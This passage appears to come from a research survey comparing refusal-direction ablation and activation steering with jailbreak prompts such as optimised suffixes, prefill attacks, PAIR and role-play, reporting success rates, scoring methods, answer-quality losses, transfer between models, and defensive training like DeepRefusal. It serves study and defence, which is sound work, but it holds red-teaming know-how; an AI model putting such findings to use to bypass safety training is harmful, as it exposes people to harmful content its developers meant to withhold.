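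Whether a prompt can come close to the altered state matters more than whether it can match it exactly, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work. Counting prompts does not settle it. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals creates $10^{1536}$ cells. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5n}$ prompts of $n$ tokens, so at 308 tokens there are more prompts than cells. The activations of real prompts may occupy only a tiny part of the space, and steered activations could then be far from all of them. But that would depend on how activations are distributed, and it does not follow from the number of prompts being finite.

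Computers also store activations with limited precision, which the theorems don't account for. In practice this seems to have little effect on whether prompts remain distinct. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions between prompts in Llama-3 or Qwen models on large test sets, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. Mishra and colleagues repeated their searches on a version of Llama compressed to 4 bits and got similar results.

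Some steering does take a model far from its usual states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering vectors with the change that a suitable prompt makes at the same layer. A Qwen model had to change verbs to the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish, with 64 test prompts for each task. The prompts contained worked examples with shuffled answers, and steering had to restore the right behaviour.

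| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Median change made by the correct prompt | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Effect of the full vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of the vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effects are percentages of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and at the natural length they had almost no effect.

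This finding may not carry over to refusal. Subtracting a difference of means moves the average harmful prompt exactly to the average harmless prompt, so the edit has a natural size, at least for prompts near the average. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they used a different kind of steering vector.

Another of their experiments suggests that an edited state can work like a natural one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a hidden value through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of the current value without changing the written token. On two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move,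 the answer changed accordingly. Later layers used the edited activation as they would an ordinary one, although it may not have exactly matched the activation produced by any prompt.

### The same behaviour from different states

Steering and prompting can lead to similar behaviour whether or not their activations match. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared how strongly each method brought out various traits in Llama 3.1 8B:

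| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Imitating public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Prompting and changing the activations scored about the same on general dispositions, but prompting did much better when the model had to draw on detailed knowledge. Access to the activations therefore doesn't always give more control over behaviour, even though it allows states that prompts cannot reach.

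Refusal shows a similar overlap. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a prefill attack that forces the reply to begin with one agreeable word. In Llama-3 8B, the success rate was 3.8 per cent with no attack, 92.8 per cent with the prefill and 99.0 per cent with steering. These rates were also measured by checking replies for stock refusal phrases.

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its activations. After the same model received this training, the prefill never succeeded, but steering still succeeded on 91.0 per cent of requests. A model can therefore resist a text attack that worked before the training and still be vulnerable to an edit of its activations. This result supports the researchers' advice to report the two kinds of vulnerability separately, but the test covered only one text attack, and other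 prompts might have succeeded.

### Context as evidence and steering as a change of prior

Another line of work treats examples in a prompt and steering as two ways of changing the same quantity. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as the persona it should adopt. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds after seeing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. On a logarithmic scale the two add up. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples supply evidence, while steering changes the prior:

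$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $o$ is the odds that the model acts on the concept, $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how much the examples add. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The probability that the model acts on the concept is $1/(1+e^{-\log o})$.

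Suppose $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the examples contribute half the square root of their number. This gives the following probabilities, with the log-odds in brackets.

| Examples | No steering | One unit of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% (−4) | 12% (−2) |
| 16 | 12% (−2) | 50% (0) |
| 64 | 50% (0) | 88% (2) |

One unit of steering has the same effect as the first 16 examples. It also lowers the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 64 to 16. In general, the crossover comes at

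$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1 8B answered yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a psychopathic or nihilistic one, after up to 128 examples. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the researchers fitted the constants for each persona and predicted averages, so the formula describes individual prompts less well.

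If the same formula held for refusal, enough examples could offset any fixed amount of steering, as long as they fit in the model's input. Bigelow and colleagues did not test refusal, though they present their work as relevant to many-example jailbreaks. The formula also has a limited range, since the effect of steering became irregular when the steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other model.

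Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples cannot be equivalent if steering reaches states that no set of examples can reach. Both accounts can be right, because Bigelow's formula predicts only the log-odds of a behaviour, while Mishra's theorems concern every dimension of an activation. Two activations can differ in most dimensions and still give the same odds, so a good fit to behaviour is not evidence that examples and steering work through the same internal mechanism. Both add to the log-odds, so the formula would fit equally well whichever one was called the prior.

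### When an edit can replace a prompt

Reproducing a prompt's effect with an internal edit is easier than reproducing an edit's effect with a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that one can always describe the effect of a prompt as a change to the activations of the reply tokens. This change is complicated because it depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, so a single fixed vector usually won't reproduce it.

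Zhu and Zhu worked out when a fixed vector can reproduce one part of the effect. They consider a single attention head at one layer. The head gives each earlier token a weight, and its output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. Adding a token $p$ to the prompt adds one more weight and value. An edit to the last existing token $t$ has the same effect on the head's output if it gives that token the new weight and value

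$$a'_t = a_t + a_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

so that one token does the work of two. Suppose $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, $p$ has weight 3 and value 6, and all other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. With the extra token, the output is (4 + 2 + 18)/8 = 3. The edit instead gives $t$ a weight of 4 and a value of 5, and the output is (4 + 20)/8 = 3. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists if some change to the token's activation alters its weight without altering its value.

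The match has strict limits. The vector depends on which later token is attending to the context, and the error grows as that token's activation changes. A layer has many attention heads, and one vector may not work for all of them. The proof also assumes the other activations stay fixed, so it does not cover a full forward pass. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to be larger when the prompt was longer or the researchers steered more tokens.

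This result is consistent with Mishra's. It starts from a known prompt token and finds a vector to replace it, whereas a jailbreaker who wanted to copy an edit would have to start from the vector and find a prompt. The vector also matches only what an attention head reads from the context, and the edited token's own activation still differs from any that a prompt can produce.

Zhu and Zhu also tested steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. In four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the reply. In one example, they steered a model towards refusal at only the last prompt token, and it began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Because such an edit leaves all earlier activations unchanged, it resembles an adversarial suffix more closely than ablation does.

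### Which version of the claim survives

No prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, at least when steering adds a fixed vector and rounding is ignored. The user's text comes after the opening template marker, so it cannot affect the activation there. If the refusal vector is subtracted at every token, the activation at that marker therefore differs from the one under any prompt by the full length of the vector. Whether this gap contributes to the loss of refusal is unknown, but the marker contains no information about the request.

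Nobody has shown that the states prompts produce at later tokens must stay far from edited states in the dimensions that control refusal. Just before the reply, the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied brings the projection onto the refusal direction close to where ablation puts it. The suffix cannot do this at the request's tokens, which come before it, but text placed before the request might.

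For many models and requests, ordinary jailbreak prompts already produce the same behaviour as the edit. There may still be no such prompt for a particular model with better training. A successful edit therefore does not show whether any prompt would succeed, and only tests that use both kinds of attack can show how well one predicts the other.

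## Success rates, coherence and answer quality compared

Comparing the two kinds of attack requires a common way to score replies. Researchers use several, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another. The choice matters because a jailbreak prompt, unlike an edit to the model, rewrites the request or surrounds it with other text, which may change how well the model answers as well as whether it answers.

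### What counts as a success

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases. A stricter method uses a classifier to look for harmful content, and the strictest measures how much the reply would help someone who wanted the harmful result.

When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe that began with baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the usual ingredients of a bath bomb. The reply contained no refusal phrase, so a phrase search would count it as a success, but their harm classifier rated it safe, and it would be useless to an attacker. A phrase search can also count a compliant reply as a refusal. An edited Qwen 72B began one reply by declining to help with illegal activities, then outlined the steps anyway.

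Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that weak scoring has led researchers to exaggerate how well jailbreaks work. They tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43 per cent of the time on GPT-4, and found that the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. In their own method, StrongREJECT, a language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and convincing it is. The score is

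$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings are rescaled from a range of 1 to 5 to a range of 0 to 1. Suppose a reply does not refuse and is rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. The rescaled ratings are 0.25 and 0.75, so the reply scores 0.5, whereas a phrase search would give it a score of 1.

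To test this method against others, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 replies to prompts from 17 jailbreaks. The table shows how much each automated method overestimated the human ratings on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

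| Scoring method | Average overestimate | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| Rating method from the PAIR attack | 0.152 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.846 |

The phrase search overestimated success by almost half the scale, and its ranking was partly the reverse of the human ranking. Jailbreaks that confuse the model could explain this, because a confused reply contains no refusal but isn't useful either.

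How researchers question a judge model also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods that use the same judge model and reports large differences in how well they agree with human labels. Methods that split the judgement into parts, as StrongREJECT does, agreed better than methods that ask for a single verdict. StrongREJECT can still score borderline cases generously, because the judge is instructed to give the higher rating when unsure, according to the version of the rubric printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

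Judges can also be less accurate on jailbreak prompts than on plain requests, which would bias a comparison between prompts and edits. Chang and colleagues found that their judge, which misclassified many refusals as compliance, was about 84 per cent accurate on jailbreak prompts and 91 to 94 per cent accurate on their other prompt sets.

A judge like this exaggerates the success of jailbreak prompts more than the success of edits, which researchers usually test on plain requests. However, Chang and colleagues checked the judge only on unedited models, and it might make different errors on edited ones. Some judges are much more accurate. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that two human raters agreed with its judge 94.8 per cent of the time. That judge's few errors also overstated the attacks' success.

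### The HarmBench comparison of 2024

Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with several prompt attacks on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They made the edit permanent by changing the weights, gave each edited model 159 requests, and scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier. They ran all the prompt attacks with the model's default system prompt. The table shows success rates in per cent.

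| Model | Edit, default system prompt | Edit, no system prompt | Suffix for each request | One suffix for all requests | PAIR | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 51.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | – | 54.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
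| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

On Qwen 7B, the difference in success rate between the edit and the suffix attack was within the margin of error, which is about 6 points for a rate near 79 per cent on 159 requests. The edit changed the model once, while the suffix attack ran a new optimisation for every request. Both succeeded much more often than human-written jailbreaks.

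On the Llama-2 models with their default system prompt, the suffix attack succeeded more often than the edit, and about eight times as often on Llama-2 70B. Removing the system prompt raised the edit's success rate from 22.6 to 79.9 per cent on Llama-2 7B and from 4.4 to 62.9 per cent on Llama-2 70B. It made much less difference to the Qwen models.

Llama-2's default prompt instructs the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. But the wording does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to edited Qwen models, the success rate fell only from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 84.3 to 78.0 per cent in the 14-billion one.

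Across 12 system prompts, success rates averaged 30.0 per cent on an edited Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3, and 76.7 per cent on an edited Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama-2 therefore seems more responsive to system prompts in general. Its edited versions can still refuse when instructed to, so erasing the direction does not remove every mechanism that can produce a refusal.

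Which figures to compare depends on the purpose. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so 79.9 per cent is the better estimate of what editing Llama-2 7B could achieve. For the suffix attack, the relevant figure is 34.5 per cent, because someone attacking a hosted model usually cannot remove the system prompt. Comparing these two figures shows which attacker is more dangerous, but it does not show which method better overcomes the same refusals, because the system prompt also differs.

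A fair test would use the same system prompt for both methods. With the default prompt, the suffix attack does better than removing refusal on all three Llama-2 models. Arditi and colleagues give no figures for prompt attacks without that prompt. Those figures would probably be higher too, given how much the system prompt affected a suffix attack in tests by Park and colleagues.

All six models date from 2023, and the ranking of attacks may be different on newer ones.

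### What erasing the direction costs

An edit could stop refusals by damaging the model in general, which would also make its answers worse. Arditi and colleagues checked for this by testing all 13 of their models before and after the edit. The table shows the change in scores, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family. MMLU covers 57 subjects, ARC covers school science, GSM8K covers school maths, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

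| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes on the first three tests are too small to distinguish from chance, and this also holds for most of the smaller models. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

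After the edit, TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by up to 5.9 points. The models probably kept their knowledge, since their MMLU scores hardly changed. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which safety training may teach a model to answer cautiously. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise. The edited version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. The edit may therefore make a model more likely to go along with false premises, which would also affect people with no harmful purpose.

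Ablation raised loss only slightly in all 13 models, including Llama-3 8B. On the original models' replies to harmless instructions, the rise was between 0.003 and 0.068.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Their classifier rated 8 of 100 replies safe after fine-tuning, compared with 15 after ablation. The loss on the original model's harmless replies was 0.273 after fine-tuning and 0.213 after ablation, though some of that difference may reflect a change in writing style.

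These tests measure the edit's side effects on ordinary questions, which the models would have answered anyway, not the quality of answers to harmful requests. The researchers also ran the four tests in the table without the chat template, so the scores may not match the models' performance in normal use. The edit may also impair reasoning models more, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses there.

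### What a jailbreak prompt costs

A poor answer to a jailbreak prompt could mean that the model is still partly refusing, or that the prompt has made the question harder to answer. Souly and colleagues separated these explanations with two experiments on 37 jailbreaks. In one, they gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained not to refuse. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so if a jailbreak lowers its scores, the cause should be reduced ability rather than unwillingness. In the other, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless MMLU questions with the jailbreaks applied.

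In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often prevented refusals in ordinary safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and lower MMLU scores from GPT-4o. This relationship may be partly an artefact, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. If a jailbreak encodes the request so heavily that the model cannot read it, the reply will contain neither a refusal phrase nor a useful answer, and the jailbreak will seem to have made the model more willing to answer but less able to. The drop in answer quality would still be real.

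In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of attack, and checked whether the answers were correct. The questions came from GSM8K, from a harder set of competition maths problems, and from a multiple-choice test on biosecurity.

They made some models refuse a topic by banning it in the system prompt, and fine-tuned others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drugs without changing the calculations. To check that odd wording alone was not the problem, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the questions that the model could answer in those versions.

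Their measure, the *jailbreak tax*, is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, before the researchers taught it to refuse. JailUtil is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Refusals do not count as wrong answers, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still have no jailbreak tax.

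The tax varied widely between attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B with a system prompt that banned maths, PAIR, the automated rewriting method, cut accuracy on GSM8K by up to 91 per cent, which would take it from the original model's 93.9 per cent to about 8 per cent. Many-example prompts and fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, as did a simple instruction, added to the system prompt, to answer questions on the banned topic. Since some attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, teaching the model to refuse had not itself removed much of it.

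Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of the reworded maths problems. PAIR and a related rewriting method got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but the attacks on this model reduced accuracy by up to 26 per cent. Such errors can be hard to notice. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but arrived at 7 when the correct answer was 20.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeds and how much it reduces accuracy, so neither figure can be inferred from the other. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. An attack that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and leaves accuracy unchanged yields correct answers to 16 per cent of the questions. One that succeeds 95 per cent of the time but halves accuracy yields correct answers to 38 per cent. Most of the answers the second attack produces are wrong,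 however, so an attacker who cannot check them might well prefer the first.

The largest losses in accuracy came from attacks that substantially change the request. PAIR's rewriting model may drop or alter a detail that the question depends on, so the researchers also tested a version instructed to change only the surrounding text. With the same instruction, a related rewriting method still reduced accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40 per cent. Erasing a direction avoids this error because the model receives the original request.

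The tax did not consistently shrink in larger models or grow with harder maths problems. Losses were similar for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But all the models tested date from 2024, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) argues that newer models keep their abilities. Nikolić and colleagues also note that an earlier study of AI agents found little loss, though it tested only one jailbreak. The tax is therefore best understood as specific to certain attacks and models, not as an unavoidable result of jailbreaking.

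### Both methods on the same models

The capability tests do not allow a direct comparison of answer quality, because Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on questions the models never refused, while Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbroken models on questions the models would refuse without the jailbreak. A small loss of quality on the first kind of question does not guarantee a small loss on the second.

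The fine-tuning attack in *The Jailbreak Tax* is the closest substitute for ablation, because it also changes the weights and leaves the request unchanged. It largely preserved accuracy, but it trained the model on correct answers to ordinary questions, which may have helped the model answer correctly as well as removing its refusals.

A direct test would erase a refusal direction from the same models and measure the jailbreak tax, which is the resulting drop in answer accuracy. These models have learned to refuse maths or biology questions as well as harmful requests. Researchers might need to compute a new direction for the banned topic, because erasing a safety direction can leave other kinds of refusal in place.

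Two studies from 2026 compare the success rates of both methods on the same models. Chang and colleagues found that twelve models, after ablation, did not refuse plain harmful requests nearly twice as often as the unedited models did not refuse jailbreak prompts. However, the underlying requests differed, and the jailbreak prompts were not tuned to these models. Mishra and colleagues tested steering and a prefill attack on Llama-3 8B with the same requests, and steering succeeded only about 6 percentage points more often. Both studies scored only refusals, so they don't show how useful the answers were.

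An average over many jailbreak prompts also understates what a persistent attacker can do, because trying several prompts can make up for much of the unreliability of any one. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the best single jailbreak had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74 on GPT-4o. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95. This is an upper estimate, because a real attacker would have to recognise which answer was best.

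### How each method fails

The table compares the main ways in which each method falls short, or does more than its user intended.

| Failure | Erasing the direction | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Few in most ordinary chat models, but many in Llama-2 with its default system prompt | Common, and dependent on the attack and the model |
| Loss of appropriate refusals | Affects every conversation with the edited model | Limited to conversations that contain the prompt |
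| Incoherent replies | Rare in ordinary chat models | More likely when the prompt encodes or translates the request |
| Evasive or wrong answers | Little loss on most standard tests, but no direct test on refused questions with known answers | From almost no loss to about nine-tenths of accuracy |
| Late reversal | Unlikely, because the signal stays at zero | Possible, but how often is unclear |
| Dependence on the exact model | Needs a direction that suits the model | Many prompts carry over, but the best one often changes |

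An abliterated model also lacks the same safeguards for everyone who downloads it, whether they want it for fiction writing or fraud. A jailbreak prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's refusals return in a new conversation.

When Chang and colleagues ablated their twelve models, at most 0.5 per cent of replies to plain harmful requests and at most 1.4 per cent of replies to jailbreak prompts were incoherent or impossible for the judge to label. Adding a vector carries a greater risk of incoherence because, unlike ablation, it requires choosing a strength. Bosco and Srinivasan, who added a refusal direction to defend models against jailbreaks, had to keep its strength below the level at which the text became incoherent.

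In a *late reversal*, a model begins to comply and then refuses. Role-play and rewriting prompts could allow this, because Chua and colleagues found that harm and refusal signals were both high during the replies to such prompts. Ablation removes the refusal signal from every token of the reply, so a late reversal would require another refusal mechanism. Most success rates are based on a single label for each reply, so they don't show how often late reversals happen. A search for refusal phrases would count a late reversal as a refusal, even if the harmful content came first.

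### Whether an attack carries over to another model

Which jailbreak works best depends heavily on the exact model. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the same template worked best for both models in 67 per cent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, so chance probably explains some of the differences, even between models from the same run.

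Large differences between templates were more stable. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3 per cent of the time on a separately pretrained model and 2.2 per cent of the time on a model from the same pretraining run. For leads of more than 20 points, the figures were 8.9 and 0.05 per cent. A test on one model is therefore a poor guide to which jailbreak will work best on a separately pretrained one, even when the developer repeats the same training recipe.

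An attacker, however, needs only one jailbreak that works. The researchers took the most effective tenth of prompts on one model and tried them on others. Compared with their success rate on the first model, these prompts succeeded 93.1 per cent as often on a separately pretrained model and 91.9 per cent as often even on one pretrained on different data. These models all had 1 billion parameters and similar safety training, so prompts may transfer less well between models from different developers.

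The success of optimised suffixes depends more on their target. In the HarmBench comparison, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time on Qwen 7B, and a single suffix for all requests succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 48.4 per cent for a suffix that also had to work across several models. On this model, requiring a suffix to work across models therefore lowered the success rate more than requiring it to work across requests.

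Refusal directions also transfer between models from the same pretraining run. In the twelve models that Chang and colleagues edited, a direction from another model with the same pretraining worked at least 81 per cent as well as the model's own. It did not need the rotation that a direction from a separate run needs. Someone who has the weights gains little from this, because they can compute a direction from the target model itself. An attacker without the weights can try existing prompts, many of which are likely to work on more than one model.

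## Training refusal to withstand ablation, and whether that stops jailbreak prompts

Ablation removes the refusal signal from every layer and every token, while a jailbreak prompt usually weakens it in only some of them. Several research groups have therefore used ablation as a stand-in for the worst possible jailbreak, training the model to refuse even with the signal removed. If jailbreak prompts work by weakening this signal, a model that can refuse without it should also resist them.

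Training refusal to withstand ablation might not stop jailbreak prompts, for two reasons. Some prompts seem to work by means other than lowering the model's internal refusal signal, such as disguising the harm, and the training might not affect them. The training might also make refusal depend on a new internal signal that prompts can lower as easily as the old one.

### Tampering and prompt attacks on unlearned models

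*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of internal attacks with prompt attacks. Most of it concerns *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The researchers used eight methods to suppress Llama-3 8B's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, making 65 in total. They then attacked each model in 11 ways and measured how much its score on a multiple-choice biology test recovered.

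Five of the attacks changed the prompt, using a hand-written text, a version of PAIR, and three algorithms, including GCG, that search for an effective string of tokens. The other six tampered with the model. Two added learned vectors to the token embeddings or to the activations at an early layer. One deleted the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the model on biology papers or unrelated text.

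None of the six is directional ablation. The attack on activations optimises a vector until the model gives the wanted answers, without requiring that vector to be related to a refusal direction. A model can also fail a multiple-choice test without refusing anything, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about refusal.

Che and colleagues arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of it, compared with the roughly 27 per cent expected if the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. The researchers suggest that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

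Other results in the paper make this less certain. Success rates for the five prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, but their correlations with tampering were generally weaker and more varied. In an appendix, the researchers take this as a sign that tampering works through different mechanisms. The 65 models are also not independent cases, because versions saved during the same training run resemble each other.

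Models that were more vulnerable to tampering by learned vectors, deleted weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict the success of the best prompt attack, including tampering among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of prompt attacks' average success.

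Fine-tuning on biology papers was at least as effective as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts might do. But retraining a model may be more powerful than prompting it, so the result could hold even if the two share no mechanism.

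### The same comparison on safety-trained models

Che and colleagues also ran all 11 attacks on nine existing versions of Llama-3 8B and scored the replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT. Developers had trained eight of these versions to refuse and one to comply with everything.

Three patterns accounted for 96 per cent of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds because eight patterns always account for all the variation among nine models. Every attack contributed to the leading pattern in the same direction, which could just mean that some models are easier to break by any method.

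The researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, which they attribute to having only nine models. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on all eight models trained to refuse. Tampering did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private attack that spreads its prompts over several turns of conversation, but this was also across only nine models. The evidence that tampering predicts prompt attacks on refusal is therefore thin, and none of it involves ablation. Training a model against ablation and then attacking it with prompts is a more direct test.

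### Refusal feature adversarial training

Ordinary refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Adversarial training does the same while something interferes with the model, and it usually has to search for a new form of interference at every step. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced this search with ablation, which needs only two averages and a subtraction. In outline, the model learns to minimise

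$$-\log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request},\ \hat r \text{ erased})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a refusal even without the direction. Yu and colleagues recompute the direction every four training steps, since a direction computed at the start may stop controlling refusal as the weights change.

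This training should protect against prompts that lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place, because the model can learn to refuse based on the harm signal. Suffixes and role-play mostly seem to work this way. The training should help less against prompts that hide the harm, and it probably won't stop prefill attacks, which leave both signals intact.

Independent evidence on the method is limited. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left it out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested a variant of their own method that recomputes the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do. On Llama-3 8B, CodeAttack succeeded on 7.5 per cent of requests against this variant, compared with 58.8 per cent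 after ordinary refusal training. GCG succeeded on 14 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent, and human-written jailbreaks never succeeded, compared with 3.0 per cent.

Ablation still succeeded on 75.8 per cent of requests. Training had made the variant much more resistant to prompts but not to ablation, the attack it was trained against. According to Xie and colleagues, the directions computed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so much of the training may have removed directions that did not control refusal. A prefill attack also succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time, as expected from the argument above. These figures come from the developers of a competing method and may not reflect how well the original performs.

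### Random ablation during training

Xie and colleagues call their own method DeepRefusal. They compute the refusal direction once, before training, and erase it at random places. For each layer $l$ and token $t$, the activation becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r(\hat r^{\mathsf T}h)$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Ablation happens only when both are 1. With the researchers' preferred setting of $p = 0.5$, the chance at any given layer and token is therefore 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four.

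The method also prepares the model for prefill attacks. Some training examples begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to switch to a refusal. The researchers removed each part of the method in turn to see what ablation contributes. The table shows the success rate of each attack on Llama-3 8B, in per cent.

| Training | Ablation | Prefill | GCG | CodeAttack | Human-written |
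|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 58.8 | 3.0 |
| With harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 4.5 |
| With ablation | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| With both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

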